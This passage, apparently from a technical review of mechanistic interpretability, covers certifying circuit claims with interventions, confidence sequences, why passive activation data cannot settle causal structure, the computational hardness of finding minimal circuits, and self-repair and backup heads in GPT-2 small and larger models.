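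The networks in the main test had one internal unit for each digit, but how each unit responded to shape and colour was unknown. An auditor recorded 3,000 images and kept every possible response that fitted them. Although there were infinitely many candidates, the researchers could check exactly whether any two disagreed by more than 0.05 in output probability. They weighted each recolouring of a digit by the change in colour, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave a weight of 1 to swapping a small digit for a large one, or the reverse.

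The table shows averages per image for the 15 networks whose structure matched the candidates. Random probing uses the same stopping rule but chooses interventions without checking whether any candidates disagree about them.

| Radius | Permitted interventions | Interventions run by ISS | Total cost, ISS | Total cost, random separating queries | Total cost, random probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
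| 0.5 | 212 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 33.9 |
| 1.0 | 757 | 37.6 | 22.4 | 28.5 | 333.1 |

At the smaller radius, 13.6 interventions were enough to certify predictions for all 212. Most of the reduction came from skipping interventions on which the candidates already agreed. Choosing the least demanding separating query instead of a random one helped less, similar to how Hauser and Bühlmann's optimised rules did little better than an informed random choice.

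The researchers then ran every permitted intervention to check the certificates. The correct model was among the candidates for 96 per cent of images, and all the certificates for those images were right. For the remaining images, 12 per cent of the certificates were wrong. A simpler version with only pure red and pure green digits had 64 candidates, and ISS never needed more than six image changes to certify a radius of 2. Six is the minimum that the logarithmic bound allows.

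The method would be harder to apply to a language model. Each certificate covers a single image, so a language model would need a new one for every prompt. The networks also stored information about each digit in one known unit, whereas a language model may spread a concept over many components.

### When every candidate is wrong

The most important failure involved three networks in which the pointer's unit had no effect on the output. In every candidate, this unit determined which of the other two digits the network selected, but in these three networks a separate part determined it. The unit and the separate part agreed on all the observed images, so the candidates fitted the data perfectly.

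ISS certified these networks correctly when it could only change the images, because the candidates still described the networks' behaviour. When the auditor could also overwrite the pointer's unit, 97 per cent of the certificates were wrong at a radius of 1. All the candidates gave this unit the same effect, so ISS did not test that assumption and gave no warning.

Khanzadeh and colleagues describe one such run in the two-colour version. To learn about the left digit, ISS flipped the pointer's unit, which was supposed to make the network select that digit. The network kept using the right digit despite the flip. ISS treated the unchanged answers as evidence about the left digit and certified a false account of it.

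The remedy is to run some random interventions after ISS has stopped. Twenty random interventions exposed 69 per cent of the wrong certificates in the main test and 93 per cent in the two-colour version at a radius of 2. Random probing from the start did better in the main test, ruling out all the candidates in 97 per cent of runs. Selecting only informative interventions means fewer are needed when the list of candidates is right, but makes errors in the list harder to discover.

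Khanzadeh and colleagues also give the number of random checks needed to catch an error that affects a share ρ of the permitted interventions. Catching it with a probability of at least 1 − β takes ln(1/β)/ρ checks. If the survivors are wrong about 5 per cent of interventions, 60 checks will reveal this with 95 per cent probability. Someone comparing circuits for the indirect object task would need random checks too, because queries chosen to separate the candidate circuits might never test a head's role if all the circuits agreed on it.

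### How many runs one claim needs

ISS compares explanations with one another, whereas Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), tests a single claim, such as "restoring these 13 heads recovers at least 90 per cent of the behaviour". The researcher specifies which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how to score each run from 0 to 1. CIF estimates a range for the average score over all these inputs and interventions, and the researcher stops when the whole range is above the target.

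Ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid with this kind of stopping. If the number of runs is fixed in advance, 738 are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. But a researcher who keeps checking and stops at the first good result has many chances to stop on a wrong estimate. CIF uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that all contain the true average simultaneously with the stated probability, however often the researcher checks.

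One way to construct them is to divide the permitted error δ among all the possible stopping points. After n runs, the margin on either side of the observed average is

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

The values of δₙ sum to δ over all n. This method does not take into account how much the scores vary, so it needs many runs even when the scores are nearly the same.

The other method works like a bet. To test whether the true average could be 0.90, a gambler starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each run by

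1 + λ · (score − 0.90)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results and limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. If the true average were 0.90, the game would be fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units would be at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 therefore rules out 0.90 with 95 per cent confidence.

Asiaee tested both methods on circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with a limit of 2,000 runs. Each run replaced the circuit's activations on a corrupted prompt with those from a clean prompt.

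| Heads in circuit | Average recovery | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Runs to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | over 2,000 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | over 2,000 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

The large difference follows from the formulas. With a score of 0.972 on every run and the largest permitted bet, the gambler's money grows by 3.6 per cent per run and passes 20 units after 85 runs. The actual figure of 102 is a little higher, partly because the bets start at zero. The Hoeffding margin takes 1,875 runs to shrink to 0.072, the gap between 0.972 and 0.90.

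A researcher who scans many components and reports the best one has to correct for this selection. The simplest way is to divide δ by the number of components. For 144 heads, the gambler would have to reach 2,880 units instead of 20, which takes about 226 runs per head instead of 85 at the same growth rate.

CIF also lets the researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure, then reweight the results so they still estimate the original average. This doesn't always save runs. In one test on a compressed image classifier, certifying a fidelity of 0.90 took 131 runs with this method, compared with 64 with ordinary random sampling.

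The certificate applies only to the interventions the researcher specified. Asiaee compared the image classifier with simplified versions of it while swapping internal values between runs. One version agreed with the original in 98.4 per cent of cases when each value had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but in only 55.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

Asiaee describes CIF as solving a problem of estimation (measuring a chosen quantity reliably from a limited number of runs), not identification (establishing that the proposed explanation captures the network's causal structure). All five circuits in the table pass the test at 0.90, including the one with only three heads. More runs would narrow the range for each circuit's recovery but could not show that any of the five was the only explanation.

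### Claims that no number of runs can settle

He and colleagues connect the two problems with a single quantity, D*. It measures how much information an average run provides for distinguishing the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false, when the experimenter divides the runs between interventions in the best way. If the chance of wrongly asserting the claim must be at most α, a method that is sure to certify a true claim eventually needs an average of at least

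ln(1/α) / D*

runs. If D* is zero, the available experiments can't distinguish the two mechanisms, and no number of runs will help.

He and colleagues constructed two small networks with the same input-output relationship after a fixed delay, one with feedback and one without. For experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay, D* is zero. Also recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. A researcher facing indistinguishable explanations should therefore try a different intervention or measurement instead of running more prompts.

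When D* is positive but small, a true claim can take many runs to certify. Suppose a set of heads transfers the donor's answer on 95 per cent of prompt pairs and the claim requires more than 90 per cent. With α at 0.05, the bound is about 180 runs. If the set succeeds on 92.5 per cent, the bound is about 800, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs. The number of runs needed to certify a circuit thus depends heavily on how close its success rate is to the threshold, which the researcher often chooses by convention.

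For GPT-2 small and the five similar models, the work needed to certify such claims was between 3.5 and 19 times the bound. Before running further experiments, He and colleagues predicted how much work it would take to certify 223 claims about circuits in seven larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of the claims, and for 89 per cent of those the work fell within the predicted range. In two models that both recalled a set of facts with perfect accuracy, they certified that the smallest sufficient sets had exactly two heads in one and exactly three in the other.

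## What is left to discover when the wiring is known

Most of the experiments in the counting results determine which way the edges point, because an oracle's observational data already show which variables are joined. In a transformer, the order of the layers determines the direction of every edge before anyone runs an experiment.

### Four experiments or none

Suppose a researcher has a list of the 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that could be connected, but doesn't know the direction of any connection and has no passive data. No pair on the list comes from a single layer, so the researcher can sort the heads into 12 groups and give each group its own colour. The largest clique has one head from each group, so by the clique-number bound of Hauser and Bühlmann, ⌈log₂ 12⌉ = 4 experiments are enough. One design numbers the groups in binary and uses one experiment per digit. If the numbers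 happen to match the layers, the experiments are:

| Experiment | Layers set | Heads set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 72 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11 | 72 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 48 |
| 4 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 48 |

For example, layers 5 and 7 are 0101 and 0111 in binary, which differ only in the digit for experiment 2. When that experiment sets layer 7, nothing in layer 5 changes, so every arrow between them must run from layer 5 to layer 7.

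The network's code gives the direction of all 9,504 connections without any experiments, because a forward pass computes the layers in a fixed order, with layer 5 before layer 7. If each head is counted separately at each position, a 15-token prompt has 2,160 variables, but these still need only 12 colours and no experiments. When the model generates text, a head in a later layer can influence one in an earlier layer through the word it helps to choose, but only in a later forward pass.

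One defense of the designs is that interventions also help to show which edges exist. Hauser and Bühlmann got more accurate graphs when they used interventional data to find the edges as well as their directions. With the layer order known, 11 experiments would be enough to find every edge between heads. For each layer after the first, the researcher sets all the heads in earlier layers to independent random values and records the heads in that layer. A recorded head then varies with an earlier head only if it receives that head's output, directly or through an MLP block.

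The weights make the causal graph between GPT-2 small's attention heads predictable. Each head writes to the residual stream in 64 directions, and a later head's value projection reads from 64. The earlier head would have no influence through this projection only if all 4,096 products of a writing direction and a reading direction were exactly zero. Nothing in training pushes them all to exactly zero, so almost certainly all 9,504 arrows from a head to one in a later layer exist.

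We still need to discover which of these connections carry a given behaviour, how strongly, and on which inputs. The answers depend on the prompt set and the score as well as on the network.

### Why passive data cannot settle it

As Asiaee points out, a network has no internal noise, so its activations are deterministic functions of its input. This makes it hard to learn which connections matter by recording activations and looking for dependences, even though running prompts takes little compute.

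Three variables are enough to show the problem. Let X be 1 if an early head detects a repeated name and 0 if it doesn't. A later head copies the signal, so Y = X. A third component, Z, matches Y on 90 per cent of prompts, and unrelated features of the prompt account for the rest. If half the prompts repeat a name, the passive data look like this:

| X | Y | Share of prompts | How often Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
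| 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | none | unknown |
| 1 | 0 | none | unknown |

The true graph is X→Y→Z, but the data fit equally well if Z depends directly on X and not on Y. Knowing that X comes before Y and Y before Z doesn't help, because both graphs are consistent with that order. The two graphs aren't Markov equivalent, since one joins Y to Z and the other joins X to Z. More prompts of the same kind only fill in the first two rows more precisely.

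Standard algorithms give a wrong answer here instead of leaving the question open. The PC algorithm, a widely used causal discovery method, starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge when it finds that the two variables are independent given others. Here, Z is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X. The algorithm therefore deletes Z's edges to both, leaving it unconnected even though it agrees with each of them on 90 per cent of prompts. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a chain of this form as an example of how determinism makes the method fail.

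Behind the failure is a rule called the intersection property:

if Z ⊥ X | Y and Z ⊥ Y | X, then Z ⊥ (X, Y)

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and | means "given". *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) notes that the rule holds when the joint density is strictly positive, which means that every combination of values can occur. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) gives a weaker condition that is also sufficient: the combinations that do occur must be connected by steps that each change one variable. Copying violates both conditions. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, but nobody can get from one to the other by changing X or Y alone.

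Hauser and Bühlmann assume a strictly positive density in their work on interventional equivalence, so that every conditional distribution they use is well defined. They conjecture that their criterion also holds without this assumption. Even if it does, the criterion describes which graphs are equivalent across all the distributions they allow, while the copying example is a single distribution that fits graphs from different equivalence classes.

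Intervening on Y by setting it at random, independently of X, solves the problem because it fills in the two missing rows. The chain is correct if Z then follows Y, and the other explanation is correct if Z follows X.

In GPT-2 small, 64 numbers determine a head's output at one position, and they are rarely identical for two different prompts. In a set of 500 prompts, a single head's output may therefore identify the prompt, which determines every other activation. An exact independence test would then find any two heads independent given a third, and the PC algorithm would return 144 unconnected heads.

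Causal discovery researchers have long known about this difficulty, but their remedies don't help much here. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) lists several, including a method for removing deterministic variables from some graphs without losing information. In a transformer, the input determines every other variable, so removing them all would leave only the input. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews algorithms that detect deterministic relations during the search, for example by measuring how much uncertainty about one variable remains given the others. These algorithms recover the graph only up to an equivalence class.

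Another remedy is to read independences from the graph with D-separation (with a capital D), a rule that accounts for variables determined by others. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) extends this rule and shows that it amounts to adding everything the conditioning variables determine to the conditioning set, then applying ordinary d-separation. For a transformer, conditioning on the prompt would add every activation. The rule would correctly imply that all activations are independent given the prompt, but it would imply this for any wiring.

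*Factored space models* (2024) argues that when some variables are functions of others, generally no graph matches the independences exactly. Its example is a list of numbers X, their mean Y, and a variable Z that equals Y plus noise. Z is independent of X given Y, and independent of Y given X, as in the copying example. The residual stream has a similar structure, because later components read only the sum of what earlier ones wrote.

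### What feature scores show about interventions

Researchers still use passive data to choose what to intervene on, especially when there are too many components to test. For example, a small network called a sparse autoencoder can rewrite a model's activations as combinations of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A researcher might look for features whose activity correlates with a behaviour, then ablate them or "steer" the model by amplifying them.

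Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined what such scores can determine about the effect of an intervention. Their target is the first-order effect, which is the gradient-based estimate from attribution patching, averaged over prompts. They prove that passive data generally can't determine it. Suppose the output is F(x) when the activations are x, and consider the alternative

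F′(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

where x₁ is one of the observed activations and ζ is a direction at right angles to every difference between observed activations. F′ gives the same output as F on every observed prompt, so correlations, statistical tests and regressions all come out the same. But a fixed edit u has an effect that differs by ζ · u. If u goes outside the span of the observed differences, a suitable ζ can give the effect any size and either sign.

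In the simplest case, the copying example, the activations are always (X, X), so the outputs F = x₂ and F′ = x₁ agree on all the data. Guo and colleagues consider a linear regression of the output on x₁ when the true response is x₂. The regression predicts that increasing x₁ by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the actual effect is 0.

Guo and colleagues then tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on 11 tasks. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so the observed differences covered at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them. A larger sample might cover more dimensions, as they acknowledge, but it would not separate activations that always move together.

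For features selected by a statistical importance score, the median first-order effect was only 3 to 5 per cent as large as the regression coefficient. When ablating a single feature caused a change, the gradient predicted its direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the regression. The regression's figures are low partly because it used only the last token position. Many of the features were active only at earlier positions, so the regression predicted zero change for them, which counted as wrong.

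The gradient predicted the effects of small steering edits almost exactly, but for edits at five times a feature's maximum observed activation, its error was usually more than half the size of the actual effect. Ablating sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient still had larger effects on new prompts than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients, for every combination of model and task. The gradient-chosen sets also had larger effects than sets chosen by the importance score in three of the four models.

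Passive activations are a reasonable source of candidates but a poor basis for predicting what an intervention will do. Because the researcher has the weights, one backward pass per prompt supplies the missing information without an experiment. Designs for unknown systems never assume this option.

### The smallest circuit is hard to find even with the weights

Knowing the weights means knowing the complete causal model, both the graph and every mechanism in it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour is still hard, so identifying the model is not the main difficulty. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are similar to a transformer's MLP blocks, and treated each neuron as a component. The table gives some of their results.

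| Task, given all the weights | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most u neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most u neurons that transfer an output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a circuit of any size and one neuron it can't do without | efficient | open |

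NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a proposed answer is easy to check, and the problems can be translated into logic puzzles for which good software exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every possible input. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out five kinds of approximation for the first three tasks, including algorithms that find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest and algorithms that are right with high probability.

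The proof for the first task encodes a well-known hard problem in a neural network: finding k points in a graph that are all joined to one another. The network has one input neuron, a neuron for each point, a neuron for each line between points, and one output neuron. A line's neuron is active only if the neurons for both its ends are present, and the output requires k(k − 1)/2 active lines. When k = 3, the output requires three active lines, so a circuit of eight neurons (the input, the output, three lines and three points) can reproduce it only if the three points form a triangle. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit in every such network could therefore be used to quickly find the largest fully connected group in any graph.

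The network in this proof has only four layers, so limiting the depth doesn't make the problem easier. Limiting the circuit's size doesn't remove the difficulty either. The obvious method is to try every set of up to k components. With 144 heads, a researcher could test all 497,784 sets of up to three, but there are about 3.8 trillion sets of exactly eight. Adolfi and colleagues show that their problem is W[1]-hard, which means that no algorithm can confine this growth to a factor that depends only on k, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal. Exhaustive search is sometimes practical, since He and colleagues found that three heads were enough to carry the answer in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads is far too large for it.

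These conclusions still hold after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, implied that FPT and W[1] differ. Its refutation removed one argument for that assumption but did not disprove the assumption, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses the assumption to recover many results that had relied on the hypothesis. The new algorithms are also only slightly faster than exponential. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the exponent as on the order of n log log n / √(log n) for n variables. With base-2 logarithms and no constant factor, this is still 0.97n at a million variables.

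All these results are about the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Redundancy, for instance, would make small circuits more common and so easier to find, though it would be harder to say which one is the explanation. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against trained networks being easy. Feedback makes the problem harder. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) shows that for networks with loops, even predicting whether the output neuron will ever fire is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. This result doesn't apply to a single forward pass, which has no loops.

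### Settling for less than the smallest circuit

The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. If components are added one at a time, in any order, from an empty circuit that fails to the full network, at least one addition must turn failure into success. Binary search finds such an addition in eight tests for 144 heads, or 4,000 forward passes at 500 prompts per test. But the resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary components. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC, which also runs in a reasonable time, succeeds because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this explains why its circuits are often larger than necessary.

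Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimal circuit, using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its six components compute

v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,  v₆ = 0

where ⊕ (exclusive or) is 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, and the duplicates cancel to leave x₂.

| Grade | What it guarantees | Example |
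|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | no smaller circuit inside it works | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit anywhere works | v₁ |

One can reach a locally minimal circuit by repeatedly testing the remaining components and removing any that the circuit can do without, until no more can be removed. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of components. For 144 heads, it could reach 10,440, or 5.2 million forward passes at 500 prompts per test. This is possible for GPT-2 small but far more than any of the counting designs need.

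A circuit can contain a much smaller working circuit even when removing any single component breaks it. In the toy network, removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, but removing both leaves v₁, which works perfectly. Wang and colleagues set three tests for their circuit in GPT-2 small: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván construct circuits that pass all three but contain smaller circuits that also pass. Removing components one at a time would be enough to rule this out if adding components never broke a working circuit, but that condition fails when components cancel one another.

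## Whether several components can be ablated at once

Components that cancel or replace one another also complicate the designs that use the fewest experiments, because those designs intervene on several components at once. The eight-experiment design for GPT-2 small sets 54 or 55 of the 144 attention heads in each experiment, so the researcher has to work out which of those heads caused each change. Whether this is possible depends largely on what the researcher records and how the heads interact.

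### Recording every head or only the answer

The small experiment counts rely on each experiment recording every head it does not set. Setting 55 heads and recording the other 89 tests 55 × 89 = 4,895 pairs at once. Most circuit searches keep only a single score, which would show how much the 55 ablations together changed the answer, but not which heads mattered or which other heads they influenced.

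Searching with a single score is closer to group testing, in which a laboratory mixes blood samples from many people and tests the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, so if the infection is rare, the laboratory needs far fewer tests than there are people. The same method would work for heads if ablating a pool of them broke the behaviour exactly when the pool contained a head that mattered. There are 487,344 ways to choose three heads out of 144, so finding three that matter would take at least 19 yes-or-no tests. Finding 26, the size of Wang and colleagues' circuit, would take at least 95.

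*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the overall score and the contributions of individual heads lead to different conclusions. Ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, or by 11 per cent. But the amount that eight other heads, known as backup name movers, added directly to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. A researcher running a group test based on the score alone could have wrongly concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

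Mean ablation, the usual method, gives a head much the same value on every prompt. So if a researcher ablates several heads at once and a recorded head changes, any of the ablated heads before it could be responsible, even if the researcher records every head. The designs avoid this problem by independently randomising the values of the variables they set.

Separating the effects of attention heads that are changed together takes a lot of data in a transformer. If each head outputs 64 numbers at each token position, 55 heads output 3,520, so a linear regression on 500 prompts can't separate their effects. One way to reduce the number of inputs is to choose two fixed activations for each head and pick one at random, with equal probability, for each prompt. The regression then has only 55 inputs, but it misses any influence that is the same for both activations.

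### AND gates, OR gates and sums

A small example shows which ablations can reveal a head. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a one-layer network in which two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, feed a component B. Each head writes 1 normally and 0 after ablation. B computes one of three functions of their total, x:

- AND gate: max(0, x − 1)
- OR gate: 1 − max(0, 1 − x)
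- ADDER gate: x, with A₂ writing 1.5 instead of 1

| Heads left intact | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| only A₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| only A₂ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, noising one head at a time misses the OR gate, whose output stays at 1, and denoising one head at a time misses the AND gate, whose output stays at 0. The ADDER gate is the only one that both methods detect.

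These gaps affect circuit searches, most of which use noising. ACDC removes whichever head of an OR gate it visits first, because removing that head changes nothing, and then has to keep the other. Mask learning also keeps only one head, and the mask's starting values determine which. Attribution patching finds neither, because B's gradient is zero while both heads are on.

Ablating both heads together reveals the type of gate. The interaction between two heads is the loss from ablating both, minus the loss from ablating each one alone:

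- AND: 1 − 1 − 1 = −1
- OR: 1 − 0 − 0 = 1
- ADDER: 2.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 0

Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 joint ablations. With 500 prompts per ablation, that is 5.1 million forward passes, which is feasible for such a small model. Testing every triple takes 487,344 ablations and 244 million passes. Testing pairs isn't always enough, because if any one of three heads can produce a behaviour alone, the behaviour fails only when all three are ablated.

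An experimenter who randomises the heads and records B can find these gates without testing each combination separately. Suppose the experiment switches A₁ and A₂ on and off by independent coin tosses. In the OR gate, B is on in every run where A₁ is on and in about half of the runs where A₁ is off. In the AND gate, B is on in about half of the runs where A₁ is on and in none of the runs where A₁ is off. B depends on A₁ in both cases, so the experiment can detect the arrow from A₁ to B.

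An exclusive-or gate, where B is on when exactly one head is on, can defeat this test. With fair coins, B is on half the time whether A₁ is on or off, so the experimenter can't detect the arrow from A₁ to B without also taking A₂ into account. This is a failure of faithfulness, and an uneven coin fixes it. If each head is on 30 per cent of the time, B is on in 70 per cent of the runs with A₁ on and 30 per cent of those with A₁ off.

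Chen and colleagues looked for all three gates in GPT-2 small by running several search methods with both noising and denoising. They labelled a connection AND if they found it only by noising, OR if they found it only by denoising, and ADDER if they found it both ways. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more. On the indirect object task, the OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, such as detecting repetition, while the AND gates combined heads with different functions.

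Searching in both directions also made the results more repeatable. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times on the indirect object task and compared circuits of 1,000 connections. On average, the noising circuits differed from one another by about 90 more connections than the combined circuits did with mask learning, and by about 22 more with ACDC. Removing a combined circuit also hurt performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuit contained more of the alternative routes.

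However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits were no better at reproducing the behaviour. The labels also depend on how many connections each search keeps. Chen and colleagues kept about the same number in both directions, which forces the AND and OR groups to be about the same size, so we can learn little about the network by comparing their sizes.

### Backup heads and self-repair

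The name movers and their backups behave much like an OR gate with many inputs. Wang and colleagues discovered the backups in 2022, when they ablated the name movers and found that other heads took over. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews the work that followed. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and called it the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues (2024) found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whichever token the model is predicting. Ablating the heads that promote a token can therefore also weaken its suppression.

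Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of it to normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before it enters a component, and part to a few MLP neurons. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

In causal terms, self-repair is a failure of faithfulness, or close to one. Suppose a head A adds its value to the score and a backup B makes up any shortfall:

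B = 1 − A,  score = A + B

The score is 1 whatever the value of A, even though A has an arrow to B and both have arrows to the score. The two routes from A to the score cancel exactly. In an OR gate, the score is instead independent of one head because the other is always on, which fixes the score at its maximum. The faithfulness assumption rules out both cases. In GPT-2 small, the cancellation is only partial, so ablating the name movers changes the score, but a search that ignores small effects could easily miss the change.

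Joint experiments can expose this cancellation. Researchers can record B to see it respond to A, or set A and B independently to see the score vary with each. Gong and colleagues did something similar when they ablated the name movers while holding the eight backups at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

To do this, a researcher has to know which heads are the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant head, so no score based on those quantities can distinguish them. Their method, CoAx, measures the effect of ablating each candidate in the normal model and again after ablating a chosen set of primary heads, then ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows.

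With the three name movers as the primary heads, there are 141 candidates, and CoAx needs 284 evaluations, or 142,000 forward passes at 500 prompts each. The change in a candidate's effect on the logits is the sum of seven interactions: one with each name mover, one with each pair and one with all three. Measuring these interactions separately for every candidate would take 1,136 evaluations.

CoAx ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the normal model. CoAx's figure fell to 40 per cent when Gong and colleagues instead ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the result depends on choosing the right primary heads. There is less evidence that the method works as well elsewhere. Across twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the rank correlation between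 a head's growth and the amount of repair it provided averaged only 0.12.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups are dormant in the first place. They point out that a single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion to the missing signal. They therefore changed the signal in one or two key neurons step by step, and measured how much each downstream component supported the right answer. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the response was close to a straight line:

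E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the signal from a prompt with the opposite answer. The constants "own" and γ are specific to the component. For example, if own = 0.5 and γ = −1, the component works against the right answer by 0.5 in the normal model and supports it by 0.5 when the signal is neutral. An ablation would make it look like a backup switching on, even though its rule had not changed.

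The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components, and negative for 52 of them. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues' figures also suggest that the backups are active before any ablation, when they already add 0.57 to the logit difference. But Ahmad and colleagues tested the larger models on only one task, judging whether a statement was true or false.

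If the rule holds, removing the signal always changes a component's effect by −γ, which a researcher can measure by testing that one pair. But pairs don't capture everything. In models with two key neurons, slightly weakening both changed the downstream components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone.

Self-repair can also have several sources at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures these sources in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, after ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text were ablated. Of the 0.97 logits the model recovered, 0.51 came from other components supporting the answer more strongly, 0.32 from weaker suppression, and 0.14 from the final normalisation.

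### Why bisection can miss the smallest set

Self-repair also undermines a common shortcut for finding how many components a researcher has to remove to change a prediction. The researcher ranks the components by their contribution to the predicted token, then uses binary search to find how many to remove from the top of the list, starting with half. For a list of 53 components, this takes about six ablations, while removing one more component each time could take 53. The shortcut assumes that once a removal has changed the prediction, removing more components never restores it.

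In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested this assumption by trying every possible cut-off in four models. Two of the models had the architecture of GPT-2 small, one with GELU activations in its MLP blocks and the other with sigmoid. The components were single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. Removing more components restored 11 to 28 per cent of the predictions that removing fewer had changed.

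| Model | Predictions changed by some removal | Restored by removing more | Bisection found the smallest number | Worst overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture, GELU | 25 | 28% | 84% | 4 components |
| GPT-2 architecture, sigmoid | 37 | 11% | 100% | none |
| GPT-2 small | 31 | 16% | 94% | 16 components |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 29 | 17% | 90% | 25 components |

The percentages are rough because there were so few predictions per model. Bisection also gave the right number most of the time. When it failed, it still found a point where removing one more component changed the prediction, though not the earliest such point. That is enough to find one of Adolfi and colleagues' quasi-minimal circuits, which only need one component whose removal breaks the circuit, but not to find the smallest number of removals.

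Oskin attributes this to components sharing inputs. Removing the components at the top of the list also removes inputs to those further down, so the remaining components no longer compute the same values. For the same reason, the effect of removing several components together differs from the sum of their contributions. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 and 64 components of the GELU model, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of that sum.

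Keeping components is as unpredictable as removing them. Oskin kept only a selected set of components in Llama-3.2 1B and removed the rest. As the set grew from 154 to 1,724 components, the model preserved its original prediction in 12, 12, 0 and then 38 per cent of cases. Oskin's explanation is that removing so many components takes the model far from its normal operation.

### Ablating random subsets

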